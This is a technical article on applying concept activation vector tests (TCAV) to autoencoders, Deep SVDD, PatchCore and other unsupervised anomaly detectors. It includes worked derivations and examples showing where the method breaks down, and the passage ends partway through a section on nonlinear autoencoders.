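# Concept-based explanation of unsupervised models and anomaly detectors

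## What is a concept test, and what does an anomaly detector compute?

Concept-based explanation methods test whether a neural network responds to ideas that people can name, such as "striped", "wooden" or "scratched". Researchers developed the standard method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), for image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes such as "zebra" or "fire engine". An anomaly detector instead gives each input a score for how unusual it is. People use these detectors to find faulty parts on production lines, fraudulent payments, network intrusions and signs of disease. Usually nobody has labelled the anomalies in advance, so the detector has no classes to sort inputs into.

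When an anomaly detector rejects a metal part, an inspector would like to know whether the cause was a scratch, a discoloured surface or the factory lighting. A concept test such as TCAV seems suited to this question, but TCAV's calculation uses parts of a classifier that most detectors do not have.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. The first layer turns the input (for an image, its pixel values) into a new list of numbers. The next layer turns that list into another, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The list that a layer produces for an input is called the input's activation at that layer. An activation of 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space, so we can describe distances between activations and directions in that space.

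A gradient is a list of rates of change. If raising the third number of an activation by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the third entry of the gradient is 2. These rates are accurate only for small changes, and they differ from one input to the next.

A classifier computes a separate raw number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. TCAV works with the logits.

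### The TCAV procedure, step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV. Its main example is testing whether a network's zebra output depends on stripes.

The analyst begins with a concept set, such as photographs of striped things, and comparison photographs chosen at random. None of these has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of the network's classes. The set can be small. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to test whether the class "dumbbell" depended on the concept "arms". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) counts as a concept anything that people can describe in natural language and attach to an input as a label, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

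The analyst then runs all the photographs through the network and records the activations at some layer *l*. A linear classifier fitted to these activations finds a flat boundary between the striped examples and the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written *v*, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

If the linear classifier also separates pictures it has not seen before, the layer carries information about the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose in the later layers. But a layer can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between encoding a concept and using it. The accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether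 the network encodes the concept, but a further calculation is needed to show whether the prediction depends on it.

That calculation is the directional derivative. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activation of input *x* at layer *l*, and $h_k$ for the remainder of the network, from that layer up to the logit of class *k*. Then

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

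The directional derivative is the change in the zebra logit when the activation moves a tiny step in the striped direction, divided by the size of the step. The right-hand side gives the same number with less computation, by multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose a layer has two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient at one zebra picture is (2, −1). The directional derivative is then 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. If the gradient at a second zebra picture is (1, −1), the derivative is −0.2, and the same step lowers the logit.

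The TCAV score is the share of class members for which the result is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in class } k}$$

If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. Schnoor and colleagues interpret values near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept on the class, values near 0.5 as neutral and values near 0 as mostly negative. Only the sign counts, so a derivative of 0.001 adds as much to the score as a derivative of 10. A high score therefore means the concept's influence is consistent across the class, but that influence can be tiny.

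One safeguard remains. A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two piles of pictures, including two random piles, and the vector perpendicular to it will be a CAV that stands for nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and run a statistical test on the resulting scores. They keep the concept only if the test rejects an average score of 0.5. The check mattered in the zebra example: at one layer "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test threw it out. (CAVs also shift with the sample of pictures behind them, which hurts most for concepts of weak influence.)

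Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score in a case where they knew roughly what it should be. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each picture, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on captions would lose accuracy. For cabs, all four networks depended mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in each. For cucumbers, the balance between picture and caption changed with the share of wrong captions, and the scores changed with it. This is good evidence for the method on classifiers, although the concepts here were very easy to tell apart.

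The medical test in the same paper is closer to what an expert would want. The model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use for that grade had high TCAV scores, and an unrelated sign had a low one. For grade 1, one type of aneurysm scored relatively high, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. This is consistent with the model often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. One doctor's reading of one model is weak evidence for clinical use, but the example shows how the method is meant to work, with the expert supplying the concepts and judging whether the results make medical sense. The test also relied on every photograph having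 a grade.

### Learning without labels, and learning from normal data only

Unsupervised learning fits a model to unlabeled examples. The model may group the examples, compress them or estimate which ones are rare. Anomaly detection is mostly unsupervised because anomalies are scarce and expensive to label. They also have little in common beyond not being normal, so a few known anomalies don't help much in predicting what the next one will look like.

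In the narrower setting of normal-only training, the developer trains the detector on examples assumed to be normal, with no labelled anomalies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an unlabelled collection as a mixture in which a share η of the examples are unnoticed anomalies, for instance because a machine had already begun to wear out when engineers recorded it. In normal-only training, the developer assumes that η is zero. The review describes fully verified normal data as rare in practice, and treats the two settings as practically the same for building a detector.

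The difference between training on a mixed collection and training only on normal parts matters more for a concept test. A few scratched parts in a mixed collection may have helped shape the network. With strict normal-only training, no scratched part did, and the network's activations may not distinguish scratches from anything else.

### Three ways to compute an anomaly score

Every detector computes an anomaly score *s(x)*, where a higher value means a more unusual input. The user picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect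 separation gives 1.

**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder consists of an encoder *E*, which compresses the input to a short code, and a decoder *D*, which rebuilds the input from that code. Its score is the squared distance between the original and the copy:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

Training makes this error small on normal examples. The network needs a bottleneck, the layer that holds the short code, because with unlimited room it could copy its input unchanged and learn nothing. The hope is that a network trained only to rebuild intact bottles will rebuild a broken one badly, but this is not guaranteed. In the comparison by Ruff and colleagues on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of industrial products with and without defects, an autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.95 on bottles and 0.35 on zippers. A value below 0.5 means that the defective zippers tended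 to have lower errors than the intact ones.

**Distance to a centre.** A one-class model learns a region that encloses normal data. Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) uses a network φ to map each input to a list of features, and measures how far that list lies from a fixed centre *c*:

$$s(x) = \lVert \varphi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the usual recipe. The developer trains an autoencoder on normal examples, takes the average of their codes as the centre *c*, discards the decoder, and trains the encoder further to bring normal examples as close to *c* as possible. The network could meet this objective perfectly by mapping every input to *c*, which would make every score zero, so developers have to constrain it to prevent this. The formula is still in use, and *One-Class Intrusion Detection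 with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) applies it to attacks on computer networks. Some versions, including the one in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026), subtract the squared radius of the sphere so that a score above 0 means "outside". With a fixed radius, the subtraction changes neither the ranking of inputs nor the gradient of the score, so a concept test would give the same result.

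**Distance to the nearest stored example.** PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, proposed, does not train a network on the products at all. It takes a finished image network, reads off activations from its middle layers for each small patch of each normal picture, and stores them in a memory bank *M*. For a new picture with patches *P(x)*, it looks up the nearest stored patch for each one and reports the largest of these distances:

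$$s(x) = \max_{p \in P(x)} \; \min_{m \in M} \lVert p - m \rVert$$

One odd patch is enough to make the whole picture anomalous, which suits small defects. Roth and colleagues also raise the score when the nearest stored patch is rare among the normal ones. Other versions vary. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), for example, averages the distances to the nine nearest entries. The paper reports 784 patches per picture and about 200,000 stored vectors for a typical product before thinning. Thinning repeatedly keeps the patch farthest from those already kept, so the remaining patches still cover the range of normal appearance.

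Keeping only a fraction of the patches barely reduces accuracy. In 2021, Roth and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD with 25% of the patches and 0.990 with 1%. They reached up to 0.996 with larger images and several networks combined. Researchers in 2026 still build on PatchCore and measure new detectors against it.

The term "normal-only" also fits PatchCore only partly. Its memory holds only normal patches, but the network that computes their features was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. That network may well respond to scratches or stains that appear in none of the product's training images. An autoencoder trained from scratch on flawless parts learns only from those parts.

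All three formulas score an input by the size of a residual, the gap between the input (or its features) and a normal reference for it. The reference is the reconstructed input in an autoencoder, a fixed centre in Deep SVDD and a stored patch in PatchCore. Some methods combine these approaches. *ProCon* (2026) stores normal patches as PatchCore does, but uses them to reconstruct the features of a new picture and scores the residual.

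### Where the anomaly is, and what it is

Detectors of this sort often already come with an explanation. PatchCore scores every patch, so analysts can arrange the scores by patch position and enlarge the result to the size of the image. This gives a heatmap, in which bright areas mark the anomaly. An autoencoder gives a heatmap from the error at each pixel. For a model such as Deep SVDD, analysts can trace the score back through the network to the pixels that contributed most.

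A heatmap marks a location without identifying what is there, so a bright spot on the rim of a bottle could be a chip, a smear or a reflection. Schnoor and colleagues make this point about heatmaps for classifiers. Schwalbe adds that a heatmap explains one input at a time, whereas a concept direction applies to the whole model. To learn from heatmaps what a detector generally reacts to, a person has to look through many of them and find the pattern unaided.

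People are not always good at judging from a heatmap what a network relied on. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues showed two kinds of heatmap to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment used classifiers and older types of heatmap, so it does not show how well an engineer reads the defect map of a familiar product.

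Heatmaps can also reveal that a detector relies on a shortcut, as in an example from the review by Ruff and colleagues. Among nine detectors for defects in wood, the best was a simple one that compares pixels and ignores higher-level features, with an AUROC of 0.947. On a picture with a liquid stain, its heatmap highlighted the vertical grain and largely missed the stain. The detector was relying on the grain, which happened to correlate with defects in this test set. When Ruff and colleagues blurred the grain before the comparison, the heatmaps moved closer to the true defects and the AUROC fell to 0.87, which they consider more realistic.

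The heatmap could expose this shortcut because grain and stain occupy different pixels, and because a person recognised the bright stripes as grain. It could not have shown whether the detector reacted to the stain's colour or to its gloss, because the same pixels would have lit up in both cases. Concept examples can in principle separate such properties, but a concept test covers only the concepts that someone thought to collect examples of, and it does not show where in the image they appear.

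### What TCAV needs and these detectors lack

Two terms in the TCAV formulas come from a classifier's labels. One is the class output $h_k$, the single number whose change the directional derivative measures. In the zebra network, it is the zebra logit. An autoencoder instead outputs an entire image, and none of its thousands of pixel values stands for "scratched". Deep SVDD outputs a list of features, and PatchCore a set of distances. Each detector then reduces its result to an anomaly score, which is the obvious substitute for the logit, though not the only one.

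The other is the class, the group of inputs over which TCAV counts. For zebras it is every picture labeled "zebra", and for the retina model every photograph with a given grade. A detector without labels has no such group. The user can take the inputs that the detector flags, but membership then depends on the threshold, which Ruff and colleagues advise setting by how harmful false alarms are relative to missed anomalies. Two users who weigh these errors differently could therefore run the same detector on the same data and count over different inputs.

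## What can stand in for the class label when a model has none?

A model without a class logit has no ready-made single number whose directional derivative we can take. An encoder, for example, may output a code of 400 numbers. A small step towards "striped" raises some of them and lowers others, and we can't tell from those changes alone whether stripes matter to the model.

The analyst therefore has to choose a function *g* that reduces the activation to a single number, and put it where the class logit used to be:

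$$S(x) = \nabla g(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The calculus works for any smooth *g*, so it can't determine which one to use. A step towards a concept can raise the value of one *g* and leave another unchanged, so each *g* measures something different about the model.

The simplest substitute for a class label is a single entry of the model's code. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) tested this under favourable conditions in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoder outputs an average code and a spread around it, and chose types designed to make each entry of the code follow one property of the image, such as position or size. They trained 120 VAEs on handwritten digits and 120 on simple shapes, then drew heatmaps for individual entries. The heatmaps were hard to read, even for the models they selected as most promising. An entry would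 respond to one image but not to a similar one, and the heatmaps for several entries would highlight the same region. Training the VAEs with stronger pressure to separate the properties did not reliably separate the heatmaps. Crabbé and van der Schaar sensibly explain that a shape's position and size both show at its edges.

### A concept score computed from the code

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, build the number from the concept itself. They average the codes of inputs that show the concept, average the codes of inputs that don't, and subtract:

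$$z_c = \mathrm{mean}(z \text{ with the concept}) - \mathrm{mean}(z \text{ without it})$$

The concept score of a new input with code *z* is the dot product $z \cdot z_c$, where $z_c$ is the concept vector. Suppose codes have two entries, and the average code is (1.0, 0.4) for smiling faces and (0.2, 1.0) for other faces. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the concept vector (0.8, −0.6). A face with code (2, 1) then scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and a face with code (0.5, 1) scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

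The concept vector is a CAV computed as a difference of means. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes this as one way to compute a CAV, alongside the usual linear classifier. Brocki and Chung then differentiate the score with respect to every pixel of the input to produce a heatmap, which they call a concept saliency map.

Their main experiment used CelebA, a collection of 202,593 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no annotations each. They trained a VAE with a 400-number code on the photographs without the annotations, then computed the concept vectors from 2,000 images per attribute. The maps highlighted the eyebrows for an eyebrow concept and the hat for "wearing hat". For "smiling", one gradient method highlighted the mouth and chin, and another highlighted the teeth and cheeks.

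The map for eyeglasses highlighted the right part of the face but not the glasses themselves. To find the cause, Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into some photographs and black squares into others, then computed concept scores for 20,000 images per colour, half of them with a square. For both colours, the scores separated images with a square from those without, but the map showed the blue square clearly and only parts of the black square's edges. The concept score therefore worked, but the step from score to pixels failed, at least for dark features. A burn mark on a metal part could be missing from such a map for the same reason.

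Brocki and Chung also tried data without annotations, the activity of 16,573 genes at 267 spots on a slice of the mouse olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that processes smell. Each gene was one input. Three genes were known to be active in particular layers of the tissue, and for each of them Brocki and Chung averaged the 50 genes with the most similar codes to get a concept vector. The maps for three other genes then highlighted the matching layers. This method needs only a few known examples to build a concept set, but it uses the model's own codes to measure similarity, so the result isn't an independent check of those codes.

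The evidence is all histograms and pictures, with no error rate, and the CelebA maps come from the images with the highest concept scores. I think this shows that the method can work on distinct, visible attributes. Brocki and Chung warn about subjective attributes such as "attractive" and about pairs such as "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick", which are hard to tell apart in the latent code.

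A concept saliency map shows which parts of an input express a concept in the model's code, but not whether the concept affects any decision. For example, an autoencoder could encode a scratch, reconstruct it perfectly and give the input a low anomaly score, and the map would still highlight the scratch.

Using the concept score as TCAV's target doesn't fix this. At the bottleneck, the gradient of $z \cdot z_c$ is $z_c$ for every input, so a step along the concept's direction always raises the concept score, and the TCAV score is 1 for every concept and model. The result can vary only at an earlier layer, where it describes how the encoder builds up the concept.

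### An output of the decoder, or of a second model

An autoencoder does have outputs, and nothing prevents an analyst from testing one of them. Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*, wrote down TCAV for this case. They had 1,165 car shapes, each a cloud of 6,146 points in space, and trained an autoencoder with an 8-number code on three quarters of them. For coordinate *j* of point *i* in the rebuilt car, the derivative is

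$$S_{ij}(x) = v \cdot \nabla_z D(z)_{ij}$$

where *D* is the decoder and *z* the code of car *x*. There are 18,438 such coordinates, so one concept yields 18,438 TCAV scores, each about whether one point moves up, forward or sideways as a car becomes sportier. Druc and colleagues call this "not particularly interesting", and for shapes and images they are right. The verdict is too harsh for data in which every output has a name. If an autoencoder rebuilds payment records, a derivative of the rebuilt amount or the rebuilt hour of day is at least readable.

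They solved this by training a second network *r* to predict a car's drag coefficient (a measure of air resistance) from its code. The derivative becomes $v \cdot \nabla_z r(z)$. The concept sets were small: 9 sports cars, 9 sedans, 30 randomly generated boxes and 30 randomly generated ellipsoids. Where the test needed a comparison set, they used 50 random cars.

The less streamlined concepts mostly raised the predicted drag more than the streamlined ones, and the contrast was clearest between boxes and ellipsoids. The comparison of sports cars with sedans did not follow the expected pattern. Druc and colleagues suggest that sedans may be more aerodynamic than they had assumed, or that the model represents the concept poorly. The score doesn't show which explanation is right. The concept vector may be at fault, even though every concept in the study had passed the significance test. A search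 of the collection for "sport" returned many of the same cars as a search for "ellipsoids", and refitting the vector gave better matches.

With a decoder, the analyst can also check a concept vector by adding a multiple of it to a code and inspecting the decoded result, which a classifier doesn't allow. Druc and colleagues did this with synthetic ellipsoids that had a bump of varying height. When only the bump varied, a vector computed from "high bump" examples against random ones controlled its height. When the ellipsoids' proportions also varied, the researchers had to compare against "low bump" examples instead to get a vector that changed the bump without affecting the rest of the shape.

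The drag score brings labels back, since someone had to simulate the drag of the cars. It also describes the drag predictor rather than the autoencoder, which learned nothing about drag. Likewise, a factory that trained a network to predict repair costs from a detector's code would learn what drives the predicted cost, which may have little to do with what drives the alarms.

### Similarity to the input's own code

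Crabbé and van der Schaar wanted a number that needs no labels and no second model. They keep the code *f(x)* of the input fixed, vary the input to $\tilde{x}$, and take the inner product of the two codes:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x})$$

If the code of *x* is (3, 0, 1), a change in the first entry counts three times as much as a change in the last, and a change in the middle entry doesn't count. Any heatmap method that is linear in the model can then explain $g_x$ as if it were a class output. If the method's pixel contributions add up to the output, their sum is the squared length of the code (here 10), minus a constant. Rotating the code or swapping its entries doesn't change the explanation, as it shouldn't, because the order of the entries is arbitrary.

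They tested the idea on encoders from three models: an autoencoder that removes noise from handwritten digits, an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled photographs by matching altered copies of the same picture. Masking the pixels or time steps that the method ranked highest moved the code much further than masking random ones. This is a reasonable but weak consistency check, because random masking is an easy baseline to beat.

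Crabbé and van der Schaar trained networks on images of digits to do one of four tasks: reconstruct the images, remove noise, fill in missing parts, or classify the digits. They then compared the networks' heatmaps. The average correlations between pairs of networks ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, and the classifier differed from the autoencoders about as much as the autoencoders differed from each other. The features a network relies on therefore depend on its training task even when the data are the same, so a concept-based explanation of one detector shouldn't be assumed to hold for another trained on the same data.

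This is a feature-attribution method: it ranks pixels or time steps and involves no concept. But a concept test can borrow its number. Write *h* for the part of the encoder after layer *l*, and *a* for the activation there. The derivative is

$$S(x) = \nabla_a \langle f(x), h(a) \rangle \cdot v \quad \text{at } a = f_l(x)$$

which equals the rate of change of half the squared length of the code. The borrowed test therefore shows whether a step towards "striped" makes the code longer. At the bottleneck itself the expression shrinks to $f(x) \cdot v$, which is Brocki and Chung's concept score again, up to scale. The TCAV score is then the share of inputs whose codes have a positive concept score. That measures how common the concept is among the codes, and it also depends on where the zero point of the code happens to lie.

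Dividing by the lengths of the codes to get the cosine similarity is worse, because an input's similarity to itself is 1, the maximum, so the derivative there is zero in every direction. *HiLRP* (2026), a heatmap method that also replaces the class logit with a similarity, compares an image with its mirror image and treats the lengths as constants in the backward calculation.

In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, that similarity to an input's own code may mean nothing to a person because it doesn't specify what the input resembles or what it is being contrasted with. They let the user choose a corpus (say, abnormal X-rays) and a foil (say, a random mixture), and explain the input's average cosine similarity to the corpus minus its average cosine similarity to the foil. They prove that this equals the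 dot product of the input's code with the difference between the mean corpus code and the mean foil code, when every code is first scaled to length 1. Apart from that scaling, it is Brocki and Chung's concept score.

Lin and colleagues compared the corpus-minus-foil score with similarity to the image's own code on X-rays of bones and joints. They started from a blurred image, restored the pixels that each score ranked highest, and averaged the predicted probability of the corpus class over the whole process. With one heatmap method and images from the same class as the corpus, the average was 0.840 for corpus-minus-foil, 0.704 for own-code similarity and 0.624 for a random ranking. With images from the other class, the figures were 0.590, 0.330 and 0.406. Own-code similarity did worse than the random ranking on those images because it ranks highest the pixels that make an image look like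 itself. The X-ray network was trained with labels, but two networks trained without labels gave the same ordering in most comparisons.

Their method can't explain a corpus the model has learned nothing about, as they point out. A corpus of scratched parts may be an example for a detector trained only on flawless parts, with no pretraining.

### The anomaly score itself

Of all these numbers, only the anomaly score decides whether the detector flags an input. With *s* written as a function of the activation *a*, the test is

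$$S(x) = \nabla_a s \cdot v$$

A positive derivative means that a small step towards "scratched" raises the input's anomaly score. The threshold doesn't affect the derivative. The gradient is the difficult part, because an autoencoder's score depends on the original input as well as its reconstruction, and in PatchCore the nearest stored patch can change from one step to the next.

An analyst can also change the activation and recompute the score. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, do this with PatchCore. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the residuals into 64 features per product, only a few of which are active at once. They then suppress or amplify individual features, rescore the images, and compare the effects on normal and anomalous ones. The comparison matters because a feature that raises both kinds of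 score equally doesn't help to tell the images apart.

### Choosing the reference group

TCAV also needs a group of inputs to count over, but its formula doesn't require that group to be a class. *CEBaB* (2022), which adapts TCAV to text models, defines the score over an arbitrary dataset, and *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) combines results for single validation images into one score for the whole dataset. Druc and colleagues counted over all their cars.

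Counting over all inputs shows how the model responds to a concept in general. An anomaly detector's inputs are nearly all normal, so the resulting TCAV score mostly reflects its response to normal inputs. If 50 of 10,000 parts have a defect, those 50 can shift the score by at most 0.005. The score can therefore help show whether more glare would make an ordinary part look unusual, but not how the detector handles defective parts.

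A cluster is the closest thing to a class that unlabelled data offer. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, show that it comes with its own logit. They work with k-means, which assigns every input to the nearest of several centres, and take the logarithm of the odds that an input belongs to cluster *c*. They use this number for heatmaps, but it is differentiable and would suit a concept test. With two clusters it is proportional to

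$$\lVert a - \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert a - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centre of the cluster and $\mu_k$ the centre of its rival. The squares of *a* cancel, so a step along *v* has the same effect on every input, and the TCAV score at that layer can only be 0 or 1 (or undefined in spirit, if the effect is exactly zero). With more clusters, the effect depends on which rival is nearest.

Users will mostly want to know about the flagged inputs. A concept score computed over these inputs shows whether more of the concept would raise their anomaly scores further, but it doesn't establish that the concept caused them to be flagged.

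Grouping inputs by the detector's errors is more useful. False alarms are normal inputs that the detector flagged. If a step towards "glare" raises the score for nearly all of them, glare may be causing the false alarms. Missed anomalies are defective inputs that the detector passed. If a step towards "scratched" lowers their scores, scratches make inputs look more normal to the detector, at least on those parts. Someone has to check the inputs to form either group. False alarms are easier to collect, since inspectors look at flagged parts anyway, whereas missed anomalies turn up only in audits and complaints.

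Choosing the group by the anomaly score and then explaining that same score is circular. For example, a detector might measure how far a part's gloss departs from normal, with *a* = 0 for normal gloss and a score of *a*². The derivative towards "glossy" is 2*a*, which is positive for glossy parts and negative for dull ones. Over normal parts, spread evenly around zero, the TCAV score is 0.5. Suppose instead that the group is every part with an anomaly score above 4. If a faulty machine makes parts too glossy one week, every part in the group has *a* above 2, and the TCAV score is 1. If it makes them too dull the next week, the TCAV score is 0. The detector hasn't changed and scores both faults equally, so the difference in TCAV score describes the batch rather than the detector.

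TCAV on a classifier largely avoids this problem because people decide which pictures are zebras, independently of the network's output. The nearest equivalent for a detector is a group that doesn't depend on the detector's score, such as all parts that an inspector found defective or all parts from one shift. If the only available group is the flagged inputs, the analyst can at least repeat the count at several thresholds and compare it with the count over unflagged inputs. It also helps to keep the examples that define the concepts separate from the inputs used for counting. De Santis and colleagues learn and label their features on one set of images and evaluate on another. When a benchmark has several photographs of the same scene, they keep them in the same set.

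Other measures can replace the share of positive derivatives. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the derivatives as well as their sign, *CEBaB* uses the raw derivative, and Druc and colleagues report both. In the gloss example, the average size would at least show that the response is stronger for flagged parts than for normal ones, which the share hides.

| Number explained | Group counted | Question answered |
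|---|---|---|
| Concept score | None (one input at a time) | Which pixels express the concept in the code? |
| Decoder output | All inputs | Does the concept raise this rebuilt value? |
| Prediction of a second model | All inputs | Does the concept raise the predicted drag or cost? |
| Inner product with the input's own code | All inputs | Does the concept make the code longer? |
| Cluster logit | Members of the cluster | Does the concept strengthen membership? |
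| Anomaly score | Normal inputs | Would more of the concept make a normal input look unusual? |
| Anomaly score | Flagged inputs | Would more of the concept raise their scores further? |
| Anomaly score | False alarms | Does a harmless concept push scores up? |
| Anomaly score | Missed anomalies | Does the concept pull the scores of real defects down? |

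## What does TCAV measure in an autoencoder trained only on normal data?

An autoencoder's anomaly score, $s(x) = \lVert x - D(z) \rVert^2$ with the code $z = E(x)$, depends on the input in two ways. The input determines the code, and it is also the target that the reconstruction $D(z)$ has to match. A scratch on a metal part always changes the target but may not change the reconstruction. TCAV takes a small step in the activations without changing the image, so it can only measure effects on the score that pass through the reconstruction.

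Kim and colleagues' directional derivative assumes that the output depends only on one layer's activations. A classifier's zebra logit meets this condition because it can be computed from a layer's activations without the pixels. An autoencoder's score doesn't meet it at any layer inside the network.

No published paper seems to have worked out how this affects TCAV, so the derivation and the small numerical examples below are original, though the geometry behind them is well known.

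### The gradient at the bottleneck

The decoder's Jacobian *J* is a table of rates of change, with one row per rebuilt pixel and one column per code entry. If the second code entry controls the width of a bottle, the second column lists how fast each rebuilt pixel changes as the bottle gets wider. Multiplying *J* by a direction *v* gives *Jv*, the rate at which the whole rebuilt image changes as the code moves along *v*.

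Write *r* = *x* − *D*(*z*) for the residual. If we hold the target *x* fixed, the gradient of the score at the bottleneck and the directional derivative along a CAV are

$$\nabla_z s = -2 J^\top r, \qquad S(x) = -2\,(Jv) \cdot r$$

The dot product compares what the step adds to the reconstruction with what the reconstruction lacks. If the step adds something that was missing, the reconstruction improves and the anomaly score falls. The test at the bottleneck therefore measures whether making the code "more scratched" would improve or worsen the reconstruction of the same photograph.

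With an autoencoder trained only on normal data, TCAV can give the opposite sign from the one users expect. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds a deep scratch as a faint one. Moving the activations towards "scratched" darkens the rebuilt scratch, which brings it closer to the photograph and lowers the anomaly score. Someone used to TCAV on classifiers would conclude that scratches lower this part's anomaly score, when the scratch is the reason the score was high.

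In a linear autoencoder, the derivative is zero. Each rebuilt pixel is a weighted sum of the code entries, so the possible reconstructions form a flat surface (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). Bouman and Heskes (2025) cite older theory in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that full training leads to the same surface as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

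The trained encoder maps the input to the closest point on this surface, so the residual is perpendicular to the surface. *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) gives a short proof using a sphere centered on the input that passes through the reconstruction. If the residual were not perpendicular to the surface, the surface would cut into the sphere, and some point on the surface inside the sphere would be a better reconstruction.

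A step in the code can only move the reconstruction along the surface, so *Jv* is perpendicular to *r* for every direction *v*, and the derivative is zero for every input and concept. It is also zero at every earlier encoder layer, because those layers affect the reconstruction only through the code.

An analyst may mistake this zero for a real result. If the derivatives are exactly zero, the TCAV score is 0, which on a classifier would indicate a mostly negative influence. The significance test does not detect the problem, because refitting the CAV gives the same 0 every time. Rounding errors can also turn the zeros into tiny positive and negative numbers, and TCAV counts their signs regardless of size. Checking the size of the derivatives as well as their signs would reveal the problem.

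Taking larger steps in the code doesn't help either. In the linear case, a step of length ε along *v* or in the opposite direction raises the score by $\varepsilon^2 \lVert Jv \rVert^2$. The code already gave the best available reconstruction, so any change makes the reconstruction worse, whatever concept the direction represents.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each part has two measurements, its width *x₁* and the depth of any scratch *x₂*. Normal parts vary in width and have no scratch, so each has the form (*t*, 0). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns to keep the width and drop the scratch depth. The code is *z* = *x₁*, the reconstruction is (*z*, 0), and the anomaly score is *x₂*².

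An expert supplies three scratched parts as the concept set and three intact ones for comparison:

| Group | Inputs | Codes | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched | (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2) | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Intact | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The anomaly score separates the groups perfectly, but their codes are identical. A classifier given only the code can do no better than chance, so the bottleneck has no "scratched" direction. The decoder computes all its activations from the code, so none of its layers has that direction either.

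Suppose the encoder also has a layer that passes on both measurements before the next layer drops the scratch depth. A classifier at this layer separates the groups without error, and the CAV is (0, 1). But a step along the CAV changes only the scratch depth, so the code and the reconstruction stay the same. Because the target is also fixed, the derivative is 0.

The detector responds to scratches, but TCAV doesn't show this at any layer. Scratching the part (1, 0) to a depth of 2 raises its score from 0 to 4. At (1, 2), the derivative of the score with respect to the input, along (0, 1), is 2*x*₂ = 4. Before the bottleneck, TCAV can find the concept, but the derivative it uses is zero. From the bottleneck on, it can't find the concept.

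The result for width is also 0. The code contains the width, so a CAV for "wide" is easy to find, but width has no effect on the score, so 0 is correct here. TCAV therefore gives the same result for the property that determines the score and for one that doesn't affect it.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Most autoencoders are nonlinear, and their possible reconstructions form a curved surface. The argument from the sphere still works for any input whose reconstruction is the closest point on that surface, because the residual is perpendicular to the surface there and the gradient at the bottleneck is zero. But a nonlinear encoder may not find the closest point. According to *Geometric Autoencoders*, the encoder's architecture may be unable to compute it, several points may be equally close, or no closest point may exist, for instance when the surface doesn't include its own edge.

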